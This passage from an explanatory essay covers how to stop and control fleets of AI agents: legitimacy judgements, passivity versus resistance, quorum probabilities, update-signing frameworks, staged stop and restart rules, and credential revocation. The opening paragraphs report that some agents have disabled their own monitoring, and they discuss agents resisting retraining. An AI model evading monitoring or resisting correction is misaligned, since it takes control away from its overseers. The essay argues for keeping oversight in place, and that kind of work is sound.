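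Agents would also have to make these judgements with little information. In June 2026, even legal scholars with access to the statutes couldn't settle whether the Commerce Department had the authority it claimed. An agent usually sees only the text in front of it, some of which an attacker may have written. An agent permitted to resist illegitimate commanders could also use that permission to justify disabling its own monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents have already disabled their monitoring without that justification.

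Active resistance seems a worse rule than passivity even when a thief has stolen the model, which is where the case for resistance is strongest. Under the constitution, Claude should not resist retraining, so a thief with enough skill and computing power could retrain it until it obeyed, and passivity might only delay the thief. But if a model fought retraining whenever it believed its trainers were thieves, its rightful owner would find it very hard to correct when that belief was wrong. Effort is better spent protecting the weights from theft.

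Passivity is more effective against a coup, because the plotters need the agents to work. If enough agents refuse, the effect is much the same as when soldiers refuse. Refusal fails if the plotters can switch to another company's model that obeys.

Attackers can also exploit passivity. Someone who can't make an agent steal may still be able to stop its work by persuading it that its owner is an impostor. The requirement for strong evidence makes this harder, and an agent can respond in proportion to its doubts. If a purchasing agent received a genuine-looking order at midnight to send all its money to an unknown supplier, it could refuse that payment, tell its owner's staff and carry on with ordinary purchases.

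If an agent that manages drug pumps in a hospital suspects an impostor, it should keep each patient's current treatment going, refuse any changes, and call the ward staff to take over, rather than simply stop helping.

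## Dividing the power to stop and to steer

An agent rarely has to judge whether its commander is legitimate if no single commander can do much harm. The company that buys parts has a bank and a model provider that can already stop its agents, even if it has no command server of its own. If it does keep a server, it can require several people to approve an order, make some orders harder to give than others, or split the fleet into groups.

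### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose three managers each hold a key to the company's server. An intruder has a 5% chance of capturing each key in a given year, and each manager has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the company needs to issue an order. Assume for now that these events are independent, so losing one key doesn't make losing another more likely.

With a quorum of *k* out of *n*, a false order succeeds if an intruder captures at least *k* keys. A legitimate order fails if at least *n − k + 1* holders are unreachable. If *p* is the chance of capturing each key and *q* is the chance that each holder is unreachable, then

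*P(false order) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n*

*P(missed order) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n*

where *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. For two of three, an intruder can capture exactly two keys in three different ways, or capture all three. The chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

The last two columns of the table show the results if captures and absences are not independent and 15% of them have a cause that affects every holder at once.

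| Approvals needed | False order | Missed order | False order, some shared causes | Missed order, some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.1% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 24.5% |
| Five of eight | 0.002% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Requiring two of three approvals leads to fewer missed orders and fewer false ones than relying on a single manager. Requiring only one of three almost never misses an order but nearly triples the chance of a false one, and requiring all three misses more than a quarter of orders. These figures slightly understate missed orders, because an intruder who holds a key can also refuse to approve a legitimate order. Counting such refusals, two of three would miss 5.7% of orders and a single manager 14.5%.

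A company can enforce a quorum by having each agent count signatures, or by splitting one key so that nobody holds all of it. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, shows how to split a secret number among five friends. The owner hides the number in the equation of a curve and gives each friend one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal the number, but two points fit every possible number equally well. Related methods let the holders sign an order together without assembling the key in one place.

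### Holders who fail together

Shared causes make a false order about 60 times more likely under the three-of-three rule. Five of eight, which looked excellent before shared causes were counted, keeps intruders out no better than three of three. Once a quorum is moderately large, making the holders differ from one another helps much more than adding holders.

The 15% in the table is based on data about equipment, not managers. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For each type of safety equipment, they estimated the share of failures that had a common cause. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 20%, while the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The share may be higher for captures because an intruder, unlike corrosion, deliberately looks for shared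 weaknesses.

If three managers use the same brand of laptop and the same login service, one software flaw can expose all their keys. In October 2024, an intruder compromised several keyholders' devices and took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender that required multiple signatures.

All three managers report to the same chief executive, who may therefore be able to misuse the agents without stealing any keys. Giving one key to an outside auditor would help, though an auditor may be harder to reach at night and will know less about the agents.

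A government can defeat a quorum of separate companies if they are all under its jurisdiction. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) warned that a government could compel one of the firms that vouch for websites' identities to issue a false certificate. It could likewise compel three keyholders in the same country to sign an order. Putting keyholders in different countries makes this harder, but it also lets a foreign government obstruct a stop that the company's own government has good reason to demand.

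Brandão and colleagues caution that a threshold alone doesn't guarantee better security than a single key, and that the extra connections between holders may give attackers more points to attack. They describe systems that spread the parts across different operators, locations, suppliers and operating systems. This costs more and gives staff more systems to maintain.

### Two-out-of-three voting

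Engineers have used quorums for stop functions for decades, usually quorums of sensors. A plant may fit a tank with three pressure sensors and shut down only if at least two detect dangerous pressure. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes this design as common in the process industry.

The table is based on sample figures in Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), an engineering firm's guide.

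| Sensors needed for a shutdown | Share of needed shutdowns missed | False shutdowns, compared with one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 in 30 | Same |
| One of two | 1 in 700 | Twice as many |
| Two of two | 1 in 15 | 1,550 times fewer |
| Two of three | 1 in 230 | 500 times fewer |

With two sensors, a plant can reduce either missed shutdowns or false ones, but it needs a third to reduce both. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule that a *k*-out-of-*n* system can tolerate *n − k* voters that fail to respond and *k − 1* that raise a false alarm.

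The 500-fold improvement depends heavily on the sensors' false alarms being independent. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula adds a term for shared causes, and that term soon dominates. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each sensor's false alarms, using three sensors instead of one reduces false shutdowns only about tenfold.

Voting also protects only against faults in the voters. The Triton attackers tried to reprogram the safety controllers, and someone who can rewrite the program that counts the votes doesn't need to fool the sensors. The purchasing company has the same problem if its server counts the managers' approvals. The agents or the bank should check the signatures themselves.

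### The Update Framework and Uptane

Until about 2010, software update systems typically depended on a single key, and anyone who captured it could send malware to every user. Samuel and colleagues describe a 2008 intrusion at Red Hat, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system. The intruder got malicious versions of a widely used program signed, apparently without stealing the key. Red Hat then had no secure way to tell its users' computers to stop trusting those signatures.

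Their answer was The Update Framework, which divides signing among four roles:

- **Root** keys determine which other keys are valid.
- **Targets** keys approve the files that users may install.
- **Snapshot** keys certify which files belong to the same release.
- A **timestamp** key confirms that the list of files is current.

Each role can require several signatures. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay online for a program to use automatically, but a thief can do little harm with it. A thief could do the most damage with the root keys, so they should stay offline, for example in a safe. The framework gives the least power to the keys that attackers can reach most easily. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses the framework, according to its *Software Update System*.

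An attacker who captures fewer keys than a role's threshold can't make a computer install a file the attacker chose. *Diplomat* (2016) tested a system built on the same principles against download records from PyPI, a library of software for the Python programming language. It estimated that the system could protect more than 99% of PyPI's users even if an intruder controlled the library undetected for a month.

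The framework has three important limits. An attacker can still block updates, although the user's computer should notice that they have stopped. Samuel and colleagues assume that the developers' own processes are secure, so the framework would not have detected the SolarWinds tampering, which happened before signing. And if an intruder captures enough root keys, safe recovery is "nearly impossible", according to the specification.

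Uptane adapts the framework for vehicles, which contain many small computers that need different software, by using two servers. The image server stores approved software and relies mainly on offline keys. The director server selects the software each car should install and needs online keys to respond quickly. An example in Uptane's deployment guide requires signatures from five of eight root keys, and from three of four keys to approve software on the image server.

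The guide recommends a single key for some of the director's jobs because an intruder who takes over the server could use every key stored there, so several keys would be no safer than one.

Uptane is meant to survive the capture of either server, but not both. An intruder who captures only the director can choose which approved programs to install, and might install a combination that doesn't work together. The intruder can't add malware to a computer that checks both servers. Some car computers are too simple to check both, so they check only the director's signature. An intruder with the director's key and access to the car's internal network could install anything on those computers.

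Uptane also does not cover malware hidden in approved software or physical tampering with the car. It secures only updates, so a similar system would not have protected Viasat's modems.

### Quick to stop, slow to steer

The company could set different quorums for different orders. It could let any one manager stop the agents immediately, require two managers to restart them, and require all three to approve new buying instructions, which would take effect a day later.

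This suits the purchasing agents because a false stop interrupts buying for only a few hours, while a false instruction could cost $2 million a day. A failed attempt to change instructions usually causes only a delay. If the managers' absences are independent from one day to the next, the chance of failing to reach all three on two days in a row is about 7%. Restarting needs more approval than stopping because an intruder who has tampered with an agent will want it running again.

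Some cryptocurrency services already work this way. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) describes Compound, a lending program governed by votes of its token holders. A group of four to six people can pause four of its functions, while any change to its code has to wait so others can inspect it. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) explains that a service needs both measures because the delay gives people time to spot a bad change, but someone must also have the authority to block it.

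These services keep unusually public records, so they are useful for comparing how fast different groups act. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 705 incidents and examines 52 interventions in detail. A fixed set of keyholders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes and an appointed council in 60 to 90 minutes, while a vote of all members took days or weeks.

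The councils were slower than the keyholders but contained a larger share of the losses, 54% against 38%. That is encouraging for quorums, but only nine of the cases involved councils, and those cases may have been easier to contain. If an intruder spent the purchasing fleet's $2 million a day at a steady rate, an extra half-hour to an hour of discussion would cost the company about $42,000 to $83,000.

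A stop that any manager can order is also open to abuse. An intruder with one manager's key could stop the agents again each time the other managers restarted them. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes a "safe pause" that any trustee can trigger. The pause ends automatically after a deadline and can't be repeated for some time.

That prevents a permanent shutdown, but it would also let a dangerous agent resume on schedule, and at first nobody could pause it again. A better rule for AI agents would suspend the key of any manager whose stop the other two have overturned, while those two could still stop the fleet.

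The power to stop can also expire too early. When attackers exploited a flaw in the cryptocurrency exchange Balancer in November 2025, its team paused the newer pools of money. But the power to pause some older pools had already lapsed, and the attackers stole from those. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such powers only after the software has met set security standards.

### When a false stop is dangerous

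Whether one approval should be enough to stop a machine depends on how much harm a missed stop does compared with a false one. Suppose the company needs one stop a year, and an intruder who captures enough keys uses them for one false stop. On the independent figures, requiring one manager's approval instead of two raises the chance of a false stop by 13.5 percentage points and lowers the chance of a missed stop by 2.7 points. One approval is therefore better only if a missed stop does more than five times as much harm as a false one.

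Purchasing agents easily pass this test, since a missed stop could cost millions. Trains on open track do too, as Poland's radio-stop shows. A command that shuts down every generator on a power grid probably fails it. Requiring three approvals is better than requiring two only if a false stop does more than about 34 times as much harm as a missed one. That could be true of a command to halt every ventilator in a hospital, but the hospital would be better off without one.

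These machines still need an order that one person can give quickly to put them in their safe state. For a ventilator, that order could be to ignore all remote changes and continue the current treatment. An intruder who gave it would delay a doctor's remote adjustments, but patients would keep breathing and staff could still adjust the machine at the bedside.

### Narrow orders and separate groups

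A narrow order causes less damage if it turns out to be a mistake. In Elem and Talmon's cases, orders that froze particular accounts or functions were slightly faster and contained 44% of losses on average, compared with 40% for orders that stopped a whole service or network. Narrowing the order didn't obviously make the response less effective, but the difference is too small to show that narrow orders work better, and people may have used broad ones in harder cases.

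A narrow order can miss something. In the Balancer attack, one network froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the money there still escaped by a route the freeze didn't cover. Staff need tools that can identify the right agent, and a broader order ready in case they can't.

Dividing the fleet also limits the damage. The purchasing company could split its 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100, each with its own server and keys. An intruder who captured one server could then spend at most $1 million before the agents' permissions ran out, compared with $10 million for the whole fleet.

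Splitting doesn't automatically reduce the average loss. If each of the ten servers has a 5% chance of capture, the chance that an intruder captures at least one is 40%. The expected loss is still $500,000 a year, because the ten servers together still control the whole fleet. But the company avoids losing the whole fleet at once, and has time to protect the other nine groups after the first capture.

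Ten groups also make a complete shutdown harder. If each group needs two of its own three managers to stop it and has a 2.8% chance of missing the order, the chance that at least one group keeps running is about 25%. If all ten servers use the same software and IT staff, an intruder may capture them together, so paying for ten servers would give the company little protection.

### What AI agents have so far

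Builders of AI agents are starting to adopt some of these designs, though many remain proposals. NVIDIA's Sentry, a reference design for hardware, monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. The paper also proposes that cancelling an agent's authority should cancel every credential derived from it, including those of the agent's sub-agents. This would make a stop more complete, but it would also increase the damage from a false one.

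Stopping an agent and deleting its identity should be separate orders. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may keep its registration and trusted relationships after someone ends its session, so staff need a way to remove it completely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) and keeps the records of retired agents. Any manager could then suspend an agent, while retiring or reactivating it would need more approvals.

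*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that the quorum for approving a system change should grow with the change's risk. High-risk changes need more approvals from a more varied set of evaluators, and some evaluators can veto them. A veto adds protection, but an intruder who captures one veto-holder can block every change, including a security fix.

Stopping an agent doesn't recall orders already on their way to other services, so *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats a shutdown as incomplete until each service confirms that it has blocked the agent's access.

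Agents that work across many companies are even harder to stop. Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Current systems instead use short-lived credentials, which work poorly for long-running agents. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process of giving an agent authority, passing it on and taking it back.

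### Open records and practice

A public record lets outsiders notice an abuse that every insider has approved. Compound's users get an automatic alert when someone acquires enough tokens to propose a change. An alert like this helps most when the change takes effect after a delay, because people can use the record of an instant order only to learn what went wrong. A copy held outside the company would also survive repairs that wiped the original, as repairs did at the Polish heating plant.

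The purchasing company might not want competitors to read its orders. It could publish the time and type of each command and show the details only to an auditor. An intruder could still learn from the published record when the agents had stopped, and the record would be useless if nobody read it.

Recovery needs practice because a quorum can fail without anyone noticing. A manager may have lost a key months ago, and the company won't find out until it needs three signatures. It could ask all three managers to stop and restart one group of agents every few months, at unannounced times. These drills would interrupt some purchases, but they would measure how often each manager is unreachable, which the 10% figure only guesses at.

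The company should also rehearse replacing captured keys. Uptane's guide recommends offline backups and, after a serious compromise, updating vehicles by hand, perhaps at dealerships, because a carmaker can't be sure it is still communicating with its own computers. If a million cars needed a visit and 1,000 dealerships could each handle 20 a day, the work would take 50 days. A carmaker that did this calculation in advance could decide which cars to call in first and which functions to switch off in the meantime.
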